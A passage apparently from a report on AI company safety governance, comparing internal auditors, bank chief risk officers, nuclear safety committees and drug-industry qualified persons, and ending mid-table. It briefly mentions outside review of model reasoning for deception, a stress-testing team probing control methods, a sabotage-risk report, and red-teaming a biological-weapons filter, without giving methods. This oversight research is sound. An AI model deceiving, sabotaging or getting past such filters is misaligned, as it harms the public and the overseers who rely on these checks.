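Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models were coming out about every 110 days, so a company on a yearly cycle could release three models between audits. They suggest keeping the yearly cycle for governance and adding quarterly or half-yearly audits in the riskiest areas, for instance after a serious incident. Automated checks could monitor system logs continuously, and auditors could complete a quick unscheduled review in six to eight weeks. Even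 the quick review would take about half the time between model releases. More frequent audits also take safety staff away from testing to attend interviews and find documents.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Its own staff know the systems and can review secrets without sharing them outside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it knows less about the company and may also want to sell it consulting. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible choice is a permanent in-house audit head who brings in outside specialists. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British bank, started with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

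### Letting auditors see secrets

Internal auditors normally expect access to anything they need. At an AI company that could include model weights, which a thief could use to run the model without safeguards. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest two tiers of access. General auditors would read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems. Technical specialists could examine weights, test results and records of security incidents in a "clean room", a computing environment with no outside network connection and no way to copy anything out.

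A company can also limit how long a reviewer has access and how much they can see. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies deception by AI models, inspect the private reasoning of its models o3 and o4-mini.

If the company still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to state openly that they can give only limited assurance. Andersen knew in some cases that WorldCom was not cooperating fully with its audits, but it didn't tell the audit committee, and the directors went on relying on its work. An AI company's auditors could avoid this by giving the board a list of every request that management refused or delayed.

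### Whether any AI company has done this

Schuett wrote that, judging from public information, none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit function. There have been few signs of change since, the clearest being Microsoft's audit of its AI safety framework.

Anthropic has something similar in its Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to show how the company's methods for controlling its models could fail. In 2025 Anthropic published an internal stress-testing review of its report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR reviewed the report from outside. The team does the sceptical part of an auditor's job, but it counts as internal audit only if it reports to the board, and neither Schuett nor Gomez and colleagues say that it does.

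Any AI company that listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange would have a year to set up an internal audit function. The exchange's rule covers risk management but doesn't specifically cover AI, so the auditors could spend their time on accounts and never review a test of whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon. WorldCom had the opposite problem, because its auditors reviewed operations while the danger was in the accounts. To make sure auditors review AI risks, the board would need to include them in the audit charter.

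### What a safety head can borrow from auditors

An auditor checks how a company makes decisions, usually afterwards, while a safety head takes part in them. In the imagined dispute over a biological-weapons filter, the safety head has ten days to get a hearing. An auditor might check three months later whether the product team had handed over all its tests and whether the directors had seen them. Only some of the auditor's protections can therefore apply to the safety head.

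| Auditor's protection | Does it suit a safety head? |
|---|---|
| Board consent to appointment and removal | Yes |
| Private sessions | Yes, but before each major release as well as every quarter |
| Access to all records and staff | Yes, with extra security around model weights |
| Plan and budget approved by the board | Partly, since a yearly plan can't predict how much computing power a surprising result will require |
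| No part in the decisions under review | No, because advising on releases is the job |

Auditors stay out of decisions, which gives them a kind of independence that a safety head can't have. A safety head who approved a model that later caused harm has a reason to defend the approval, and one who delayed a harmless model has a reason to insist that it was dangerous. Better reporting lines won't remove these incentives, so someone else has to check the safety head's work. This is a good reason for an AI company to have both a safety head and an internal auditor.

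The same person shouldn't head both safety and internal audit, even at a small company. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, when an audit head temporarily takes on another role, an independent third party must check that area during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards. If one person held both jobs, outsiders would have to audit the whole safety function.

Recruitment raises a similar difficulty, because the people best able to audit a company's safety tests are often the ones who designed them. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend a cooling-off period before new auditors review their old team. A year seems long when testing methods change so quickly that some of a former tester's knowledge would be out of date by the end of it. During that year, the new auditor could examine something they had no hand in, such as security against theft, while an outside specialist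 reviews the tests.

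## Chief risk officers in banks

A chief risk officer (CRO) oversees risk-taking across a whole bank without running any of the businesses that take the risks. Unlike an internal auditor, the CRO takes part in the bank's decisions while it is still making them. A safety head at an AI company has a similar job, and the comparison is especially useful because researchers have tried to measure whether CROs make banks safer.

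### The office in law

In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) require large bank holding companies, which own banks, to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has more detailed standards for the banks themselves. Bank supervisors from many countries agreed on the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), whose current text is in the *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026). Each country decides how to apply the principles.

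| | Federal Reserve | OCC | Basel Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets | Banks with at least $50 billion in assets | Large, complex and international banks |
| Reporting line | To both the board's risk committee and the chief executive | One level below the chief executive, with unrestricted access to the board | To the board or its risk committee |
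| Pay | Must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk | The board or its risk committee approves it each year | The board or its risk committee approves it, along with the budget |
| Limits on the role | None stated | No executive from a business unit may oversee risk staff | No responsibility for revenue, and in principle no second job such as finance chief |

None of the three gives the CRO a fixed term, though from January 2027 India will ordinarily require a term of at least three years, according to caalley's *RBI consolidates governance norms for risk, compliance and audit functions* (2026).

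The Federal Reserve leaves banks to work out what kind of pay is consistent with a CRO's objectivity. A bonus tied to this year's profits would seem to compromise it, since the CRO would earn more by letting risky deals through. Shares that the CRO can't sell for five years are harder to judge, because some bad loans take longer than that to go wrong.

The OCC expects risk staff to tell the board about significant cases in which they and the chief executive assess a risk differently, and to report a chief executive who fails to hold business units to the rules. A CRO who bypasses the chief executive to raise these matters with the board is therefore acting as the regulator expects.

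Most banks under these standards may soon be exempt from them. In a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, the OCC proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would reduce the number of banks covered from 38 to eight. It also asked whether to abolish the standards. The OCC argued that directors and staff spend time on prescribed procedures that they could spend on the risks themselves. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) listed no final rule as of December 2. But Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that in August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, adopted related rules that direct examiners towards material financial risks.

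If the OCC goes ahead, banks whose parent companies have more than $100 billion in assets will still have a CRO under the Federal Reserve's rule. But the OCC's explicit instruction to report disagreements with the chief executive will no longer apply to them, and that is probably the part of the bank rules an AI company would most want to copy.

### What happens when a unit breaks a limit

A bank's risk appetite is the total amount and type of risk it decides in advance to accept. Risk limits divide that total among its business units. Suppose a board decides the bank must not lose more than $2 billion in a severe recession. The CRO sets a limit for each business unit, and risk staff regularly estimate what each unit would lose if property prices fell by 24% and markets dropped.

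| Unit | Limit | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial property lending | $900 million | $1,080 million |
| Home loans | $600 million | $420 million |
| Trading | $500 million | $380 million |
| Whole bank | $2,000 million | $1,880 million |

Suppose a bank's property lenders are $180 million over their limit, but the bank as a whole is still within its risk appetite. Under the OCC's standards, the bank should already have a procedure for this. Staff identify the breach and grade its severity, which helps determine when and how they tell the board, the internal auditors and the OCC. The bank writes down how it will resolve the breach, and the people responsible face consequences that depend on its size and whether they have breached a limit before.

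The lenders could sell loans or buy protection against defaults until the estimate falls to $900 million. They could also ask for a temporary exception, which the Basel Committee expects risk staff to monitor and report to the board. A permanent limit of $1.1 billion would bring the combined limits to $2.2 billion, so the board would have to take $200 million from the other units or openly accept more risk.

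Someone could also suggest that a 20% fall in property prices is more realistic than 24%. If losses shrink in proportion, the estimate drops to exactly $900 million and there is no longer a breach, even though the bank still holds the same loans.

A limit helps the CRO because the board chose the number before anyone had a particular deal to defend. If lenders exceed the limit, they have to explain why, and the CRO doesn't have to prove that a recession is coming. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had to prove that their seals would fail. The CRO keeps this advantage only as long as executives can't easily change the limit, change how lending is measured against it, or replace the CRO.

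### HBOS, Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks. In 2009 he told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the bank's directors about its aggressive sales culture, and that the chief executive, James Crosby, had then dismissed him. Moore said Crosby chose a new head of risk from the sales side who had never worked as a risk manager. HBOS replied that KPMG, the accounting firm that audited the bank, had investigated Moore's claims and found no merit in them.

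The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported in 2013 on the near-collapse of HBOS in 2008. It found that the bank's central risk department had low status, and that successive heads of risk lacked experience in the field and knew that their best hope of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank.

Keeping Moore might not have saved HBOS. He had objected mainly to how it sold products to ordinary customers, while the largest losses came from lending to companies. Rules on dismissal would have helped him, but they would have done little for successors who didn't want to quarrel with their future bosses. The Basel Committee notes that some banks deliberately rotate staff between risk and business jobs, which spreads knowledge and raises the standing of risk work. Judging by HBOS, though, at least the head of risk shouldn't expect to return to a business job.

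Madelyn Antoncic was the CRO of Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008. She kept the job for years but lost influence over decisions. She warned against taking on too much risk as Lehman competed harder with its rivals. She told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the US government's inquiry into the crisis, that senior people were pushing so hard "that the wheels started to come off". In 2007, Lehman moved her to a job dealing with government regulators. Former employees have said that executives sometimes asked her to leave the room when they discussed risk.

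Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, found that Lehman raised its overall risk limit from $2.3 billion to $4 billion in three steps between December 2006 and December 2007. The bank also left some of its largest property and private-equity investments out of its stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis. Lehman had set the limits itself, and Valukas concluded that American law gave executives the discretion to exceed them. A required seat at the meeting would have let Antoncic object, but her objection would have had an effect only if directors had refused to raise the limit.

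Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology companies, had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, while interest rates were rising fast. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

In its review that April, the Federal Reserve found that the trouble had begun well before the vacancy. The bank had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, about when its CRO left the role, the bank changed its model to assume that customers would keep their deposits longer. This lowered the measured risk, but the bank still owned the same bonds. Supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, but few were about interest rates.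 They had planned to lower its rating on interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they did so.

The CRO vacancy at Silicon Valley Bank removed the person best placed to dispute the new assumption. But a CRO was in office during most of the earlier breaches, so filling the post sooner might not have been enough. A bank could at least forbid changes to limits and risk models while it has no CRO. The supervisors' record also gives some support to the OCC's complaint that examiners spend too much time on procedure. But a 2023 rule proposal in the Federal Register cited reports that attributed that year's bank failures partly to poor governance and risk management. The OCC did not supervise Silicon Valley Bank, which had a state charter and about $200 billion in assets. A national bank of that size would fall well below the OCC's proposed threshold.

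### Evidence from larger groups of banks

The inquiries into HBOS, Lehman and Silicon Valley Bank, like the one into Challenger, looked only at failures. Researchers have compared many banks to find out whether strong risk officers help in general.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) scored the strength of risk management at 72 large American bank holding companies from 1994 to 2009. These companies held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. The score reflected factors such as the chief risk officer's rank and pay relative to other executives and the experience of the board's risk committee. The paper compared the scores with tail risk, meaning the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of days in a year.

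Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better stock returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next, even after the researchers controlled for permanent differences between banks. The researchers also cite earlier work on mortgage lenders, which found lower default rates where the risk manager received a larger share of top executives' pay.

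According to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose CRO reported to the board instead of the chief executive had better stock returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. This supports giving CROs direct access to directors, in contrast to the experiment in which internal auditors toned down their warnings to an audit committee. But the study covers a single crisis, and shareholders' returns are an indirect measure of safety. A board that insists on hearing from its CRO may also be more careful in other ways.

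*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017), a sociological study, found a more worrying pattern: banks made more use of new and complex derivatives after appointing CROs. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults. The study examined 157 of the largest American banks from 1995 to 2010.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin offer two explanations. The first is that many CROs wanted to maximise profit for a given amount of risk, not to minimise risk. If a bank with a $2 billion limit carried only $1.4 billion of risk, such a CRO would see the unused $600 million as a missed opportunity rather than a safety margin. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell said these officers saw derivatives as tools for bringing risk "up to the edge of allowable limits". The second explanation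 is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances afterwards. Once a bank had a CRO, its other managers may have become less careful.

Derivatives are an imperfect measure of risk, since banks also use them to reduce it. Even so, the first explanation applies to any office that works with limits. Staff who don't know exactly where danger begins may stay well away from it, but once a limit is written down, they may treat everything below it as permitted.

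### Whether careful banks choose strong risk officers

The link between strong risk management and lower risk could arise because cautious banks, which would have been safe anyway, hire powerful CROs. But banks that plan to take large risks could also hire powerful CROs to control those risks, which would make the CROs look less effective than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of both. Banks with thinner capital and larger derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk management, as the second possibility predicts. To separate the two possibilities, they looked at how banks responded to heavy losses during Russia's 1998 financial crisis. The banks with the highest tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and their scores rose no faster than other banks' scores, which suggests that they did not learn from the experience. A bank's attitude to risk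 therefore seems fairly fixed, and it shapes both the risks the bank takes and the CRO it hires. Further statistical tests suggested that changing attitudes could not explain the whole link, but Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that cause and selection are very hard to separate.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a cleaner test possible. It required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to appoint a CRO, and those with at least $10 billion to set up a risk committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues followed 94 bank holding companies from 2005 to 2015. They compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, but neither requirement had a clear effect of its own. The first comparison gave weak evidence that CROs increased risk, and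 the second found no effect.

This is the best evidence on whether simply requiring a CRO helps, and it suggests that the requirement doesn't help much. It is weaker evidence about powerful CROs, because Balasubramanyan and colleagues could see from company filings whether an executive had "risk" in their title, but not whether that person really reported to the board. Some banks may have treated the post as a nuisance and filled it accordingly. The years after 2010 were also fairly calm for American banks, and a good CRO might make little visible difference until a crisis.

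Lower risk may be the wrong test of a bank's risk office. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, found that setting up a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average, but they argue that a committee can be valuable anyway. Many large, complex banks had created one before the law required it. A bank earns money by taking risks, so a good risk office might help it take the amount it intended, which could be more than before. That may satisfy shareholders, but it is less reassuring for people outside the company who would bear the losses.

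### What differs at an AI company

Banks can measure losses from bad mortgages and bad trades in money, so they can add them up. They hold capital, which is money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set a minimum ratio of capital to assets, with riskier assets counting for more. If the bank in the example has $20 billion of capital and loses $2 billion, it still has $18 billion.

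AI risk has no agreed unit. Nobody can add the chance that a model helps a terrorist make a virus to the chance that it helps a thief break into a bank, so a board can't set one total and divide it among product teams. A bank that has taken too much risk can sometimes fix the problem by raising more capital, but an AI company has no reserve that could absorb the deaths in a pandemic, so it would have to change the model, its safeguards or who can use it.

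Banks can also check their forecasts against what happened. The Basel Committee expects them to do this, and they have decades of records on unpaid loans. AI companies have no such record for catastrophes, so a badly designed test could go uncorrected for years. Banks have less of an advantage with rare disasters, because their records of those are also thin. Ellul and Yerramilli mention the neglect of events that seemed unlikely as one explanation for the financial crisis.

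An AI company can still copy the procedure for limits, with a separate limit for each danger. For example, the board could decide in advance that the company won't release a model if skilled testers get past its biological-weapons filter within 100 hours. In the imagined dispute ten days before launch, the head of product argued that the testers were more skilled than any real attacker. With a limit like this, the company would have decided months earlier how skilled the testers should be, before anyone had announced a launch date.

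The failures of Lehman and Silicon Valley Bank also suggest that only the board should be able to loosen a limit, and that anyone who changes a test should have to report the old test's result alongside the new one. Neither rule would stop product teams from doing just enough to pass. The safety head could discourage that by reporting how close each model came to the limit as well as whether it passed.

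A CRO who sits on a bank's credit committee and approves a loan may be reluctant to criticise it afterwards. Some banks therefore let the CRO veto loans but not approve them, according to the Basel Committee. A safety head who approves a model may likewise want to defend the approval later, so an AI company could let the safety head block a release but have a product executive sign the approval. The safety head might still feel responsible for a model they chose not to block, but the product executive would be on record as having decided to release it.

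The Federal Reserve's rule on pay may be the easiest to copy. A safety head who owns a lot of the company's stock loses money when a delay lowers the share price. The company could pay the safety head in cash instead, with enough to compete with the stock other senior staff receive.

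## Safety review committees at nuclear plants

A bank relies mainly on one senior officer to challenge its risk-taking, while nuclear plants divide that job among several groups. An owner can't silence a group by dismissing one person, and a group can include experts from outside the company. But most committee members have other jobs, and they usually learn about the plant from papers its managers write.

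### Reviewers at an American plant

The table draws mostly on *Operational Review* (1981), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for the officials who judged whether an owner was fit to run a plant.

| Reviewers | Members | What goes to them | Whom they advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site committee | Plant staff from several disciplines | Proposed changes to equipment and procedures, tests, and unplanned events | The plant manager |
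| Off-site review board | Senior people from outside the plant's operating staff, often with outside experts | Safety-related operations in general, including licence changes and violations | The company's senior nuclear executives |
| Independent safety engineering group | At least five full-time engineers | Maintenance, modifications, and lessons from this plant and others | A senior technical executive who is not responsible for producing power |

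Quorum rules kept plant managers from dominating the off-site board. Under the NRC-endorsed industry standard, only a minority of the quorum could have line responsibility for running the plant. Licences added further details. NRC (2020), an entry in the regulator's public archive, describes how one owner revised the licence pages on its two review boards after a 1986 NRC request. The new pages required two people to be at least department managers. A department manager can contradict the plant manager more easily than a junior engineer can, but may also worry more about the cost of a shutdown.

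Every plant also has quality assurance staff, who audit and inspect safety-related work. Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations requires them to report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety (quoted in NRC, 2009). The rule doesn't specify how high that level must be.

The NRC added the engineering groups after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down. The engineers had to work at the plant full-time, but they reported to an executive elsewhere. Each needed an engineering degree and at least two years' experience, including one in nuclear power. They checked that staff were doing maintenance and operations correctly, studied problems at other plants, and sent management a summary at least once a month.

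This design was strong on paper because the engineers could watch the work themselves, and the managers who wanted the plant running didn't control their jobs. But the engineers could only recommend changes. NRC's *Independent Safety Engineering Group (ISEG)* shows this limit in one plant's licence. An engineer with two years' experience may also find it hard to argue with a plant manager who has twenty.

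### The British duty to consult

Licence Condition 13 requires every licensed nuclear site in Britain to have a nuclear safety committee. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Technical Inspection Guide* (March 2026) sets out the condition in full. The committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the company's operations. Five members, one of them independent, must attend each meeting. The company must consult the committee on matters such as the plant modifications that matter most for safety.

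A member doesn't count as independent if they benefit from the company in any way beyond their committee fees, which excludes employees, directors, contractors and consultants. Retired staff can qualify only if another independent member serves with them. By this test, a professor who earned consulting fees from an AI company couldn't count as an independent member of its safety committee.

The regulator, ONR, approves the committee's terms of reference, can reject any member, and receives a full record of each meeting within 14 days. The committee can only advise. ONR doesn't want it to approve proposals, because responsibility for safety should stay with the company. But if the company intends to reject any of the committee's advice, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and explain why.

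The duty to report rejected advice gives that advice some of the force of a veto without giving the committee control of the plant. Executives can still go ahead, but they have to defend the decision to an authority with power over their licence. The weak point is the definition of advice, which ONR limits to recommendations that, if ignored, could significantly harm nuclear safety or breach a licence condition. The company needn't report rejecting anything milder, so a chair who wants to avoid a quarrel could record a serious warning as a "point for consideration".

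The rules also let a company get advice on an urgent safety proposal without a full meeting, if the regulator has approved the arrangements. The company should still consult as many members as practicable and bring the matter to a full meeting as soon as it can. It can't use this route for operational or commercial convenience. An AI company under the same rule couldn't skip a meeting just because it had already announced a launch date.

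Committees that meet occasionally can't inspect much themselves, and ONR doesn't want them to be responsible for detailed checking. British nuclear companies therefore also employ full-time reviewers, often called internal regulators. The Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2025), a voluntary industry guide, recommends giving these reviewers authority to "go anywhere, look at anything" and a way to take a concern outside their own management chain. It also recommends that the company's most senior leaders endorse these powers in writing and commit enough people to the work.

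### The hole at Davis-Besse

The water that cools the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Some of this water leaked through a cracked nozzle in the reactor's steel lid. On March 5, 2002, workers repairing the nozzle noticed it tip to one side. They looked more closely and found a hole in the lid about the size of a football.

Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, down to a thin stainless-steel lining that was not designed to hold back the reactor's pressure but had done so. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing cooling water. GAO (2004), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, called the discovery the most serious safety issue for the country's commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island.

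The industry and the regulator had both considered this danger in 1993 and concluded that staff would notice a leak before it did much damage. That depended on staff being able to see the lid, but at Davis-Besse a surrounding structure made it hard to inspect or clean. In 1990, engineers proposed cutting access openings in the structure. The company cancelled the plan in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then postponed it at least 11 times, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*.

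### What the reviewers saw

The plant's safety engineering group had a chance to object to one of these delays. Shortly before the refuelling shutdown in spring 2000, managers asked whether the openings could wait for another two shutdowns, or about four years. The engineers asked whether the company was sure it couldn't do the work sooner, but agreed that it didn't have to happen immediately. Mario DeStefano, one of the company's investigators, described this at a meeting with the regulator in August 2002 (NRC, 2002). "You could tell they felt uneasy about it," he said. Jack Grobe, who chaired the meeting for the NRC, said that even the independent group had "a production focus".

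An independent reporting line clearly wasn't enough. Considering one postponement at a time also made delay easier, since people can readily agree that one more will probably do no harm. The engineers might have answered differently if managers had asked whether the plant should run for a decade without a good view of the reactor lid. A company can guard against repeated delay by requiring a full review by the board after, say, the second postponement of any safety improvement.

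The off-site review board heard about some of the warning signs, along with a reassuring explanation. From late 1998, boric acid kept clogging the air coolers in the building around the reactor, and rust turned up in the radiation monitors' filters. Plant staff attributed the rust to Magnaflux, a product used to test metal for cracks. In July 1999 the board heard that the coolers would soon need less cleaning because the amount of Magnaflux was falling, according to the timeline in FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), a presentation by the plant's operator. That November an independent laboratory found that the rust particles had probably come from a steam leak.

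In 2001 the board pointed out that an active leak was fouling the coolers. The staff already knew this but had not seriously tried to find the source, and the board's observation didn't lead them to do so.

The company also didn't usually invite board members during reactor shutdowns because everyone was too busy. Shutdowns were the most useful time to visit, since workers could examine the lid only then. Lew Myers, the operator's chief operating officer, told the NRC that not inviting members during shutdowns was common in the industry and that a shutdown would probably be a good time to bring some of them in.

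Quality assurance auditors gave the most misleading report. During the 2000 shutdown, workers failed to remove all the acid from the lid, partly because of the schedule. Someone took away the cleaning equipment after the first day without consulting the engineer in charge. The auditors still praised the "aggressive cleaning" and the engineers' persistence, based on paperwork. Myers said the auditor had obviously never gone to look at the lid.

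By Myers's account, the same department had correctly warned a year earlier, in 1999, that the plant investigated faults poorly, that the same problems kept coming back and that nobody was tracking the trend. "As a senior team we didn't do much with that," he said. Better access would have improved the 2000 audit, but the problem in 1999 was that managers were not obliged to respond.

### Shared assumptions

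Davis-Besse's managers, engineers and reviewers had largely learned the same things about boric acid. Many at the plant believed it would dry into harmless crystals on a hot reactor lid. Tests had shown that boric acid in solution could eat away about four inches of steel a year, but few people at the plant or the NRC seem to have known this. A reviewer with a separate reporting line can still hold the same mistaken belief as the people under review. The wider American nuclear industry shared this belief, but committee members from another industry or country might have questioned it.

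The operator's investigators blamed its management. They found that since the mid-1990s managers had concentrated on production and done the minimum that regulations required. Bonuses for senior people rewarded production more than safety. Staff treated a problem as minor until someone proved it was serious, much as NASA managers had before the Challenger launch. The investigators also thought that following the existing procedures would have prevented the serious damage.

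The NRC task force concluded that the damage at Davis-Besse was preventable, and it criticised the NRC itself along with the company and the industry. The number of engineers at the plant had fallen from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001, and several of those who remained were each responsible for many systems. The NRC had set up an office after Three Mile Island to study long-term patterns in reactor problems, but closed it in 1999 to save effort. NRC staff had also collected signs of trouble at Davis-Besse without connecting them.

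After inspectors found dangerous cracks at another plant in 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked owners of similar reactors to examine their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until spring. The NRC prepared an order to shut the reactor down, then accepted a compromise date of February 16. During the resulting inspection, workers found the hole that the internal reviewers had missed. They found it sooner than they would have without the NRC's pressure.

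The NRC later fined the company more than $5 million, according to the agency's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. The company replaced the plant's senior managers, created a vice president for oversight, and planned to give safety more weight in its bonuses.

### What became of the American requirements

By August 2002 Davis-Besse no longer had an independent safety engineering group. Myers said that another of the company's plants had also lost its group and replaced it with a board that reviewed the quality of engineering documents, a change he considered an improvement. The board may have been better at catching poor analysis, but checking documents is narrower than watching how people run a plant.

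Off-site boards have lasted longer. Holtec, which owns the Palisades plant in Michigan, describes a current board of senior experts and executives from inside and outside the company. But *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee*, a bulletin from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposes removing the licensing requirement for such boards. Owners could then scale them down to what they need to satisfy INPO, the industry's peer-review body. This would let a board spend less time on routine papers and more on real problems, which might have helped at Davis-Besse. It would also replace a condition of the plant's licence with an expectation that the industry sets for itself.

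A broader revision began in May 2025, when President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations and finish within 18 months. The independence clause in Appendix B was still in force on August 26, 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules. That clause protects quality assurance staff but doesn't require a plant to have an engineering group or a board with outside members, so those requirements could disappear without any change to Appendix B.

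### TEPCO's oversight office

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. Two years later, TEPCO set up a Nuclear Safety Oversight Office and hired John Crofts, a British safety specialist from outside the company, to lead it. His deputy, Naohiro Masuda, came from TEPCO. According to TEPCO's *Overview of the Nuclear Safety Oversight Office*, the office had about 20 members, monitored the nuclear division and made suggestions to it, and reported to the board of directors.

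The Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee, a part-time group of Japanese and foreign experts led by former NRC chairman Dale Klein, also advised TEPCO's board. The company thus had both a full-time internal office and an outside committee, each with access to the directors. On paper, this was more independent oversight than most companies in any industry have had.

Serious failures followed anyway at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's largest nuclear plant. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's pass to enter the central control room. The company also failed to provide adequate substitutes for faulty intruder detectors. In 2021 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority barred TEPCO from operating the plant and did not lift the ban until the end of 2023.

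These were security failures, and TEPCO's oversight office and the committee together did not prevent them. The office was created to prevent another meltdown and may have paid less attention to passes and alarms. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it missed the problem, lacked authority over it, or raised it without effect. British internal regulators often cover security as well as safety, but each company decides how far their job extends.

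On the regulator's instructions, TEPCO formed a new independent committee in June 2021 rather than leaving the inquiry to its existing reviewers, who would have been judging their own work. According to TEPCO's *Partial Loss of Function of Nuclear Material Protection Equipment* (2021), the committee assessed the company's account of the facts, its analysis of the causes and its culture.

Klein's committee continued to advise on restarting the plant. Its *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Station Unit 7 Restart Preparations Status Report* (2024) describes a five-day visit in which a team inspected the site and interviewed staff. According to TEPCO's *International Observers and Nuclear Safety at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*, Klein later watched an emergency exercise and said the performance had convinced him that the plant was ready to restart, though he warned its staff against complacency.

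TEPCO restarted Unit 6 in January 2026. Klein may well have been right about the plant, and he had far more experience than most outside advisers. But an adviser can't learn much from one exercise about everyday habits such as checking passes. An adviser who has publicly declared a plant ready may also find it awkward to raise doubts later, as a risk officer may after approving a loan. British safety committees face less of this pressure because they don't approve anything.

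### Committee or single officer

A committee can catch mistakes that one person would miss. If each of five members independently has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw in a safety proposal, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

That advantage shrinks if the members all depend on the same papers from management. If there is only a 50% chance that those papers contain the fact they need, the committee's chance of finding the flaw falls to about 42%, and adding members could never raise it above 50%. A single full-time officer with access to the raw data would do better with a 55% chance of noticing the flaw. A committee also loses part of the benefit of having several members when they share a mistaken belief, as at Davis-Besse.

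Outside members have less to fear from the chief executive, and they may have seen the same problem elsewhere. But they know less about the company and can't drop in on a worried engineer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from the company's departments, resembles a plant's on-site committee more than its off-site board.

Responsibility is clearer with one officer than with a committee. When five people agree to a delay, each can assume that another has checked the details. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the committee chair to record differences of professional opinion, which makes it harder for members to avoid individual responsibility and for managers to present a split decision as unanimous.

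A safety head and a review committee can work together at an AI company. In the imagined dispute over a biological-weapons filter, the safety head would have the time and access to collect the failed tests. A committee that included outside biologists and security experts could then judge whether a real attacker could repeat them. Its members should see the raw results and talk to the testers, because relying on a summary from the head of product would put them in much the same position as the board at Davis-Besse.

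The company would need to appoint the outsiders and clear them to see secrets well before any launch, because ten days is too short for that. It could also copy the British quorum rule, so that executives couldn't hold a meeting when no outsider was free. If the chief executive wanted to release the model against the committee's advice, the directors should receive the written reasons while they could still stop the release.

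## Legally accountable qualified persons in the drug industry

Under European medicines law, a drug company can't lawfully sell a batch of medicine until a named individual, the qualified person, has certified it. This gives the qualified person more power than safety committees at nuclear plants, which can only advise. The qualified person is often an employee of the company, and the authorities can suspend them for neglecting their duties.

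European law gives almost the same title to two different officers. The batch qualified person (batch QP, or just "QP" in the industry) checks each batch of a medicine before sale and can tell whether the tablets contain what they should. The qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (QPPV) runs the company's monitoring of side effects once patients are taking the medicine, and is supposed to notice if correctly made tablets are damaging people's livers.

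### What the law requires of each

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) created the current framework for both posts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) and Module I of the European Medicines Agency's guidance on drug safety monitoring add detail on the QPPV.

| | Batch QP | QPPV |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Normally a four-year degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a similar subject, and two years' experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer | Adequate knowledge of safety monitoring, and help from a medically trained person if the QPPV has no medical training |
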